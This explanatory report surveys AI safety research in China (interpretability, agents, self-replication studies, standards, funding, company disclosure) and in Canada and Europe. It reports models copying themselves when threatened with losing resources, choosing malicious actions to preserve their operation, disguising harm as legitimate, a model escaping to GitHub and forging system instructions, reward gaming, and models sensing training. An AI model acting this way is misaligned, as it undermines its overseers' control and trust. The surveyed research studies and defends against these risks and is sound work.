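Interpretability accounts for few of the papers, although its share grew in 2024. The count is low partly because Concordia AI's database excludes interpretability papers on small models, which researchers often use because they are cheaper and simpler to study. China may therefore have much more interpretability research than the database shows. In work that the database does include, a Peking University group reported that it could read a model's representation of someone's beliefs from the model's internal activity. In more recent papers, researchers try to locate the components that make a model refuse harmful requests.

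Work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools, falls into several of these categories. In 2024, 17 papers in the database had "agent" in the title. Interest surged in early 2026 with the popularity of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that prompted several warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group published a security framework for it, while the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an auditing tool. Researchers from a government think tank, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a flaw in the software and supplied a patch. Practical security engineering of this kind, for products already in use, makes up a good part of what Chinese researchers now publish on agents.

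### Self-replication and other loss-of-control risks

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai posted a preprint, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, claiming that AI systems can copy themselves. It is the Chinese result that bears most directly on loss of control. The title refers to a list of five lines that AI should never cross, which scientists from China and the West had endorsed in Beijing that March. The list included autonomous replication. The Fudan team tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba. Meta's model produced a working copy of itself in half of the trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine out of ten.

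The main objection is that the title overstates what the experiment established. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the access they needed, so the result shows that the models could do it but is little evidence of whether they would do it unprompted. The experiment also left out the hardest part of a real escape, which is obtaining computers elsewhere and keeping the copies running while people try to shut them down. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the Fudan study addresses the ability to undermine control but not the tendency or the opportunity. The study has some value as a warning because neither model was among the strongest available at the time.

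In 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether 21 models would replicate without being instructed to. Concordia AI reports that more than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". This answers part of the objection to the Fudan study, but "uncontrolled" may not fit every case. In one situation, a service faced a sudden surge in demand. Ordinary cloud software starts extra copies of a program when that happens, so a model that did the same might have been responding sensibly. In the other situation, the model was about to lose some of its computing resources. Replication there is more worrying because it looks more like self-protection.

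The laboratory reached a less alarming overall conclusion in a broader assessment of about 20 models, released in July 2025 alongside the framework it had written with Concordia AI. For each risk, it set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks.

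The broader assessment placed most models below the yellow line for self-replication and some reasoning models above it. Within a few months of it, the same laboratory published another study in which self-replication looked like a problem for more than half of the models. The two studies used different situations and different standards for failure. Neither percentage estimates the chance that a deployed model will try to copy itself. The tested models are also out of date, since developers have released several stronger generations since mid-2025.

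In a 2026 study, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telephone company China Mobile put ten frontier models in dilemmas where they could complete a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten chose wrongly more than 65 per cent of the time. According to Concordia AI, the researchers identified two triggers, a threat to the model's own continued operation and loyalty to a particular client. Models with stronger reasoning abilities behaved no better, though they tended to break rules openly and justify it instead of deceiving anyone. The rates are also hard to interpret. They are high partly because the researchers left no honest way to finish the task, which is rare in everyday work. The finding about reasoning may matter more, because it suggests that such misconduct won't disappear as models improve.

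By contrast, researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents caused harm mostly through incompetence, while stronger ones more often presented harmful actions as legitimate. Both studies give reason to doubt that more capable models will be safer by default, but their findings differ on whether greater ability leads to more or less concealment.

Other teams have concentrated on remedies. Tianjin University's AIR system responds after an agent has done something harmful. Its developers report success rates above 90 per cent at detecting incidents, repairing the damage and preventing a recurrence. Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG monitors agents and tries to explain why they went wrong. Its developers say it does this better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although its largest version has only eight billion parameters. The laboratory has released the monitoring models and 500 human-checked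 agent interactions, so others can test the claim. So far, the evidence for both systems comes mainly from their developers.

### SafeWork-R1 and the argument over safe design

SafeWork-R1, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025, is an attempt to make a model safer during training instead of adding safeguards afterwards. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, believes that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and the project is meant to apply that principle. The researchers started with an open model from Alibaba. They reported that its scores on safety benchmarks rose by nearly half on average, with no loss of general ability, and that the resulting model did as well on safety as leading American models of the time.

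Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions how new the method is. The laboratory first trained the model on worked examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could check. Most frontier model developers follow much the same steps. People who call a system "safe by design" usually mean something more radical, such as an architecture that is easier to interpret or a mathematical guarantee about the system's behavior. Logogram also finds that other SafeWork projects have less to do with major risks, since they cover topics such as hallucinations and the efficient use of computing power.

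The criticism of the label is fair, but it doesn't show that the method failed, because a standard technique applied with better data can still produce a safer model. The benchmark scores are better evidence of whether the method worked, though they have a weakness common to safety research everywhere. A model can learn to answer test questions well and still behave badly in situations the tests didn't cover.

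### Originality and rigour

Many Chinese safety papers closely resemble Western ones. The host of The Cognitive Revolution thinks nearly every paper he picked out has an American counterpart. He compares the Fudan self-replication study with work by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, and a Chinese benchmark for deception with research by Apollo Research in Britain. A 2025 paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Zhou as its last author, cites a Western proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI in its opening paragraph. When Tsinghua University opened its safety hub in July 2026, speakers put the logos of Western safety organisations on their slides to credit earlier work.

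At an event around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, the host saw a presentation on confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that a developer could switch off or remove. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic published a similar method in the same month. Neither team is likely to have copied the other's finished work, though both could have drawn on a 2024 paper that introduced the underlying technique. The Chinese team had not yet published its paper, so nobody outside the team could compare the two methods in detail.

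The host says he has not studied some of the papers closely enough to criticise them, so his comparison rests largely on titles and abstracts. He also chose his nine examples to show how familiar the work would seem to an American audience, so they will include few papers that break with Western ideas, even if the database has plenty. The comparison is good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers share an agenda, but it cannot establish how much of the Chinese work is original.

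The sharpest criticism is about conceptual clarity. Logogram's writer examines a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence by Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, and six colleagues. They recommend that AI systems develop a "consciousness" like that of humans, but elsewhere they treat consciousness as what would lead a system to escape human control. They also propose evolutionary algorithms, which improve a design through repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give machines human values. A paragraph later, they call this extremely difficult and turn to simulating an entire human brain.

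The writer sees similar problems in the "Causal Ladder", which Zhou and his colleagues devised to rank safety techniques. It puts unlearning on the lowest level and learning from feedback on the next, although both often work by fine-tuning a model to avoid bad behaviour. It also lists "scalable oversight" as if it were a finished technique. The term means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, which researchers are still working towards. The Logogram essay attributes such problems partly to a lack of the scrutiny that Western safety researchers give one another online.

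These examples are weaker evidence about the papers in Concordia AI's database, because Huang's paper appeared two years before the database begins. Both it and the Causal Ladder also discuss what researchers ought to do, and such discussions are easier to write loosely than experimental reports. The same critic says that Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. AI Frontiers describes the laboratory's risk evaluations as building on the best international practice. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Hendrycks directs, included a ByteDance team's paper on unlearning in its list of the best safety papers of 2023.

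As evidence of quality, Concordia AI reported that in the spring of 2024, eight of the 11 key groups had an anchor author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked among the top 2 per cent of scientists in their field by citations. Its researchers call these measures incomplete and slow to reflect change. The measures are also a poor guide to the quality of safety research, because a professor can earn such honours for work on computer vision and then supervise a weak paper on safety.

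Independent replication would be better evidence of the quality of this research than awards or titles. Several Chinese teams have released models, benchmarks or test data, so outsiders can check their results. Fudan's claim about self-replication and Shanghai AI Laboratory's claim that a small monitor outperforms GPT-5.2 are specific enough to be proved wrong. The evidence so far supports a favourable view of the best Chinese work on testing models, but more doubt about the broader theories of how to make advanced AI safe.

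## Who does safety research in China, and who pays for it

Most Chinese safety research comes from universities and state-backed laboratories. China has almost no small, independent non-profits like those that built the field in the United States and Britain. Its largest safety institutions also train models, advise ministries or write technical standards, and safety research competes with that work for staff and money.

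### Laboratories and universities

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of frontier safety research, according to ChinaTalk. It has a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. But *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that the laboratory's main purpose is to support China's AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. The laboratory develops its own family of language models, InternLM, and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models that includes other groups' tests of truthfulness and resistance to attack. For its 2025 risk assessment it used Inspect, software from the British government's AI safety institute.

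Tsinghua University in Beijing does both technical and policy work. Its Institute for AI International Governance studies policy and organises an annual forum for Chinese and foreign experts. The safety hub that opened in July 2026 belongs to the university's College of AI and is too new to judge by its research. Speakers at the launch said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres that bring safety researchers together, and counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. They plan to send students abroad and host foreign residents. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who attended the launch, found no English-language coverage of it.

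Besides the alignment work described earlier, researchers at Peking University found a flaw in DeepSeek's R1 model that made it reason without stopping. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, both a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree and random characters triggered it. Fudan University in Shanghai is best known for its self-replication experiment, but it also has a governance centre that publishes policy commentary. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, for example, two of the centre's research assistants, Liu and Yuan (2026), discuss that report's findings.

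Beijing has two other institutes with similar names but different roles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit founded in 2018. Logogram describes its mission as advanced research and support for the city's AI sector. BAAI trains its own models, and IAPS's researchers think its main contribution to safety has been bringing people together, for instance at the safety forum of its yearly conference. The municipal government's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, directed by Zeng Yi, is unusual among state-backed bodies because it focuses mainly on safety. It appears to be the "Beijing AI Safety Institute" that released the auditing tool for OpenClaw.

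Concordia AI works outside the universities and the state. Besides its database and newsletter, it runs a public website that compares 47 frontier models by capability and safety in five areas of risk, from cyberattacks to loss of control. It launched the site's second version in July 2026, and earlier in the year it was hiring seven people for research, events and safety testing. ChinaTalk also describes "safety-as-a-service" companies that are trying to profit from safety work. Customers will pay for some of this work, such as checks on a product before launch, but probably not for a theory of how future systems might deceive people.

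### State testing and standards

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, contributes to safety mainly through testing. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. Companies register their models, and CAICT runs the tests and issues certificates. It can recruit companies partly because it leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the main industry body. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding later followed up on three Chinese benchmarks and judged CAICT's the most regularly updated.

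In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". According to ChinAI, CAICT anonymises most of its results. Policymakers can still learn how common a weakness is, but a business choosing between two models usually can't tell which one has it.

In 2025, CAICT's published results from the benchmark narrowed to hallucinations and the security of coding models. Version 2.0, from February 2026, added a category for frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices, which seldom produced harmful text but in many cases did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year included only some of the new categories, and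 Concordia AI could not say when the rest would follow.

TC260, the standards committee, writes the documents that define safe practice for companies. In March 2026 it moved AI safety from a group that also dealt with quantum computing to a new working group, WG9. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. His deputies come from CAICT and the national cybersecurity emergency team, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information technology. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. TC260's priorities for 2026 are more practical. They cover AI companions, guardrails, personal data, the grading of applications by risk, and agent safety, which is the item closest to loss of control.

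So far, TC260 has included frontier risks more readily in its guidance than in firm requirements. An early version of its standard for generative AI mentioned deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, but according to IAPS, the first draft of the more authoritative national standard did not. In September 2026, TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, notes that the framework is guidance. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer an AI service to the public. Regulators can inspect how these companies trained their models, but independent evaluators have no right to follow the training as it happens.

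The same few people hold positions at several of these institutions. Zhou runs a laboratory that publishes safety papers, and he chairs the group that drafts safety standards. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of his deputies, and both help lead CnAISDA. A researcher close to this circle may be able to influence national policy more directly than an American counterpart could. But the circle is small, and ChinaTalk stresses that a body like TC260 offers few positions.

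### CnAISDA: a network, not a testing agency

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. In Chinese it is called a network, which describes it better than "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition whose members, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, keep their separate identities. Its address is at Tsinghua. Its most prominent figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

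Well-connected experts did most of the work of creating CnAISDA. They wanted a Chinese body that could talk to the AI safety institutes that the United States and Britain set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, although many observers had expected an institute that would test models at home after a 2024 Communist Party policy document called for an "AI safety supervision system". Singer and colleagues argue that making CnAISDA a network spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. They also think officials probably support it more because China wants a say in global governance than because they fear catastrophe. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little record in AI safety, and they suggest it may be there to advocate for industrial development.

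When Singer and his co-authors studied CnAISDA in June 2025, it did not test models itself. That October, the same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers that it had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own, although an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. ChinaTalk gave a similar account in autumn 2026, reporting that CnAISDA relies on people already employed by Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and other institutions. Members did the new testing work of 2026, such as CAICT's larger benchmark, under their own names. CnAISDA therefore does not seem to have become a testing body, though its members now plan to test for more risks than they did when it began.

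### How money reaches researchers

Private donors pay for much of the independent safety work in the West. A ChinaTalk writer estimates that they give $250 million to $600 million a year, and says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". China has enough rich people to fund such work. *Forbes* counts 539 billionaires there, with a total of $2.2 trillion, and 989 in the United States, with $8.4 trillion. American billionaires are nearly four times as wealthy in total, but American charities received about 27 times as much as Chinese ones in 2023, $557 billion compared with $21 billion.

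Part of the explanation is legal. Chinese charity grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, but corruption scandals damaged public trust in it. The 2016 Charity Law gave charities clearer legal status and tax incentives, and in return required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership. The state wanted private donors to fund services it already favoured, without creating independent centres of political influence.

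Chinese law allows donations to AI safety but steers donors towards causes that officials already recognise as useful. In 2023, health received 37 per cent of donations, education 25 per cent and scientific research about 10 per cent. Companies supplied 77 per cent of Chinese donations that year and individuals 22 per cent, whereas in the United States individuals gave 67 per cent and companies 7 per cent. This matters because donors who back unpopular ideas are usually individuals, and companies that need regulators' goodwill have less reason to take that risk.

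The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, may have affected AI safety even more, because it restricts foreign foundations that might otherwise have funded the research. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, so an American foundation can't just send a grant to a group in Beijing as it could to one in London. The public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad before the law, and 80 to 90 per cent from within China in the years after it. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the government would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks.

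Chinese donors could in principle fill the gap, though that would mean a huge shift in giving toward a new and little-known cause. They gave about $2 billion to scientific research in 2023, and matching ChinaTalk's estimate for the West would take between an eighth and just over a quarter of that sum.

The state funds most safety research in China through the budgets of universities and government-backed laboratories, so comparing philanthropy alone understates the field's funding. State money can support large teams and expensive computing that a small non-profit often can't afford. But it is hard to tell how much of these budgets goes to safety, and the amount depends on senior people who have other goals to meet.

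In San Francisco or London, a graduate who worries about AI can earn a good living working on AI safety. In China, the same graduate can take a poorly funded PhD or compete for a handful of posts, and is otherwise expected to find a "real" job. ChinaTalk's writer, who used to live in Beijing, says that AI safety is more of a hobby for many people there.

The funding also affects which questions people ask. When that writer took an interest in the subject in 2019, ideas that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction, and Western researchers could pursue them because they didn't need approval from anyone important. In a system that runs through universities and ministries, a young researcher needs a supervisor, a publishable result and usually a topic that senior colleagues respect. A question already established abroad is easier to defend at home, which may be one reason so many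 Chinese safety papers resemble Western ones. It cannot be the only one, because researchers everywhere read the same literature. Universities also have advantages, since safety research moved into them faster in China than in the United States and Chinese students can therefore encounter it as an ordinary part of computer science.

### What companies publish about their tests

Chinese AI companies could pay for safety research themselves, and they hold most of the information about how their models behave. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, tried to measure how much of that information they share. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of those specific models (3.6 per cent), and only nine (1.1 per cent) had one at or before launch. It found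 no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no qualifying result.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that a result counted only if it included a number or a substantive finding about harmful outputs, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim to have trained or tested a model for safety did not count. The researchers searched model cards (the fact sheets that accompany a release), launch notes and technical reports. They did not treat a result for a main model as covering its other sizes and versions.

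That last rule lowers the percentage greatly. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough report on the largest, it scores one out of eight. The total also includes 116 research models alongside 741 meant for products, and it goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT. The share of important recent models with a published result is therefore probably higher than 3.6 per cent, though the published totals do not show by how much. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

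The count also includes only published results, and a company could have tested all its models without publishing any. Some testing certainly happens, because Chinese rules require certain public services to pass a security assessment before launch. The host of The Cognitive Revolution reports that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. That doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, because a company can be counted among the five after publishing results for a single model.

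SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its count can't show how large the gap between the two countries is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but they also release smaller versions and updates, and their score under the same rules is unknown. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful for judging catastrophic risk, and it doesn't depend on the number of minor releases.

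The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has graded both Chinese and American companies. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave all three Chinese companies a D or D-minus, and no company scored above the C range. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* adds that DeepSeek, Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they share some of the SemiAnalysis count's limits. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is slightly more favourable to Z.ai, describing it as more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products.

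In some respects, China requires more of its AI companies than American law requires of American ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. But the incident reports go to the authorities, and Colville notes that companies don't have to tell the public. Official channels can also replace voluntary disclosure. Z.ai once kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, but it has since taken the list down and says future findings will appear in state databases.

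Technical papers are one of the few other sources. In 2026 DeepSeek voluntarily disclosed that a model had reached GitHub, a site for sharing code, by a route its developers had not blocked. The model had also tried to forge system instructions and had brought down internal systems. This disclosure is more informative about loss of control than many benchmark scores. Other companies have been less open. MiniMax has written frankly about how its models game their rewards when writing mathematical proofs, but not about whether they try to leave their test environments.

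### The Seoul commitments and the pledges in China

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries, including China, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers, which called compliance elsewhere patchy. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found in summer 2026 that the Chinese frameworks had still not appeared. His best guess is that companies and officials in China both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would seem to be overstepping.

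That may be part of the reason. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in 2025, so the subject is not forbidden, but a state-backed laboratory may have more freedom than a private company. Chinese companies have also made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them signed a pledge that closely follows the Seoul text, and in February 2026, 13 signed further commitments on agents.

Accounts differ on what became of the 2024 pledge. AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA had hosted a second, slightly stronger round in July 2025 and that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader replied that the "second round" was only the industry alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of how they were carrying out the first pledge. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means very little. However, the companies' accounts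 are self-reported and do not replace the frameworks that the signatories promised in Seoul.

### Is money the main obstacle?

A ChinaTalk writer argues that AI safety work in China is held back mainly by material constraints, not by ideology. The strongest evidence is that Chinese law would make it hard to build an independent safety group in Beijing, even with staff and a foreign donor willing to support it. The writer also met many talented people there who would have liked to work on safety full-time, but this is weaker evidence because someone interested in AI safety will naturally meet others who share that interest.

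The growth in papers only partly fits this argument. The number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose steeply between 2023 and mid-2026 with hardly any private donations, so established professors can evidently find money for publishable technical work. The shortage affects people without established academic posts, and work that journals and conferences don't reward.

Chinese donors can also fund AI safety research without creating an independent charity. Seventy per cent of the country's largest philanthropists already give to education, and a billionaire who feared that humans would lose control of AI could endow a research centre at Tsinghua. One or two such donors could finance a sizeable field, according to ChinaTalk. The lack of a Chinese equivalent of Coefficient Giving is therefore partly evidence of what rich people in China care about.

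Money explains even less about safety research at the companies. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, concluded from the World AI Conference in July 2026 that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. Several people told the society that American limits on computing power leave these laboratories with fewer resources for testing, according to its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This is plausible, since thorough tests of agents need a lot of computing power. But export controls were also among the main grievances at the conference, so people there had a reason to stress the harm they do, and a company needs hardly any computing power to publish results it already has. ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026, may be a sign that priorities are changing.

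The government could also pay for much more safety research if it thought the matter urgent. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank gave work on loss of control medium-to-low priority, which may partly explain the shortage of public money for it. Beijing restricts foreign donors because it distrusts independent organisations, so those restrictions would probably remain even if it came to see AI safety as urgent.

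Funding and the laws that govern it are a good explanation for why China has so few independent safety groups, but not for the lack of company safety frameworks, since writing one would cost a business the size of Alibaba very little.

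## Safety research in Canada, Europe and the rest of Asia

Canada has a large independent non-profit devoted to AI safety, LawZero. China has almost no organisations of this kind. LawZero was founded by Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Private donors first funded it, and two governments have since promised it far more money. Public money also supports much of the safety research in continental Europe and the rest of Asia, mostly through universities and small national institutes.

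### Mila and LawZero

Bengio earlier founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, as a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. Mila (2026) describes itself as the world's largest academic centre for deep learning, with a community of more than 1,500. Most members work on machine learning in general. In summer 2025, Mila opened an AI Safety Studio to turn research into usable tools. According to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*, the studio concentrates on psychologically vulnerable chatbot users.

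The studio's first tool, released in July 2026, is an open-source model that flags chatbot replies that might encourage suicide or mishandle a young person's distress. It checks one reply at a time, so it could miss a conversation that becomes dangerous gradually. Mila called the release an early version and published no accuracy figures with the announcement. The tool is safety research in the broad sense and has little to do with loss of control over AI.

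LawZero grew out of Mila and still has its offices in Mila's building. At its launch in June 2025 it had 15 staff and US$30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff. The executive director told Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that he could see that number reaching 100 within a year and eventually well over 300.

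In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, about seven times its funding at launch. Canada is to provide C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

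The ministers who announced LawZero's funding talked about jobs and technological sovereignty as well as safety, so their motives overlap with those of the Chinese officials who expect Shanghai AI Laboratory to strengthen the national industry. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Government pressure will be harder to avoid now that two governments are its largest announced backers, although nothing suggests that either has tried to steer the research.

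### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would predict what happens in the world without aiming for any particular outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of current models to goals that nobody specified. A language model first learns to imitate people, who generally want to survive and get their way. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to influence its audience. The researchers propose changing the training data, the training objective and how the finished system releases its answers.

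An ordinary language model is trained to imitate sentences like "the earth is flat" when they appear in its data. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a certain person claimed this on a certain date. It would use plain factual statements only for things like direct measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. If someone in the data begs not to be switched off, the system should treat the plea as evidence about that person and not as behavior to imitate.

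The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after updating certain prior beliefs on all the data. The target is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where P_0 is the prior, D_n is a dataset of n statements, y is the claim in question and x is the context. The predictor's own answer, Q(y | x), should come as close to the target as possible. Training uses only the data and the prior, never the consequences of acting on an answer, a property Bengio and his co-authors call consequence invariance. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about some state of the world.

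The last part is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the software withholds the answer. LawZero's first product is likely to apply the same check to other companies' AI agents and block actions that look too dangerous.

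Because the predictor checks the safety of its own answers, one with hidden aims could report that its harmful answers were harmless. The paper's main theorem addresses this objection. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors make up a tiny fraction of those that training could produce, and that training does not directly favour them. As a much simplified illustration, if a catastrophe required 20 particular misjudgements, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of arising by accident, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10^20.

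The weak point of that illustration is its assumption that errors are independent. Errors in a neural network often share a cause, such as a gap in the data, and 20 misjudgements with one cause could be about as likely as a single one. The theorem depends on dangerous predictors being rare at each level of training error, not on full independence. The paper argues that this rarity is plausible, but only experiments on real networks could show whether it holds.

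Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge other limits. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for doing it. Their guarantee covers hidden goals inside the predictor, not ordinary errors or deliberate misuse, and it would not stop somebody from building an agent around the predictor. The guarantee also holds only relative to the posterior, so even a perfect Scientist AI would miss a hazard if the data contained no sign of it.

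LawZero has also published experiments on existing models. In one study listed on its research page, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. They either blanked out some of it, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise. The models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to tell the two disturbances apart. A model with that ability might be able to detect when it is in training and behave differently afterwards. Anyone with the same open models can check the result, which makes it a more immediate contribution than Scientist AI.

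### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. The institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with its American counterpart, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. According to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the Canadian body started with C$50 million over five years. In its national strategy of June 2026, the Government of Canada promised C$50 million to expand the institute, but did not give a time period or say whether this was in addition to the original sum. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports a further C$2 million in December 2026 for research on cyber defence, days after the government disclosed an attack on its own systems.

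The institute does much of its work through other organisations. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, funds projects that scientists propose. CIFAR's share is C$27 million, equal to more than half of the institute's original budget.

In 2025 CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects (Davidson 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten of them were one-year grants of C$100,000 each (Brooks 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other two were probably the larger networks that CIFAR launched that November, on AI-generated evidence in court and on inequality between languages. In February 2026 four more Canadian projects joined a British-led alignment programme, each with up to C$165,000 a year in funding (Brooks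 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

CIFAR's subjects include loss of human control, but the projects it has highlighted mostly address more immediate problems. One team is building a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation. The Vector Institute in Toronto assessed the reliability of 11 leading models. Such work fits the institute's remit, which covers fraud and impersonation as well as systems that might hinder human oversight.

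Canada's AI safety institute has published little. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should report about their tests, is listed under July 2026, 20 months after the institute began (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). Some of its work may be confidential. In April 2026, the AI minister said that the institute was looking at OpenAI's safety protocols (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Its renewed partnership with its British counterpart may include staff exchanges and joint evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*). These could give the institute access to more testing experience than it has in Canada.

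### Germany, Switzerland and France

The best-known safety results from continental Europe come from university groups that attack AI models to find their weaknesses. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen released AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers. They ran it on more than 50 models that other researchers had published as resistant to attack, and all but one were less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Many developers had tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak, and AutoAttack made this much easier to detect.

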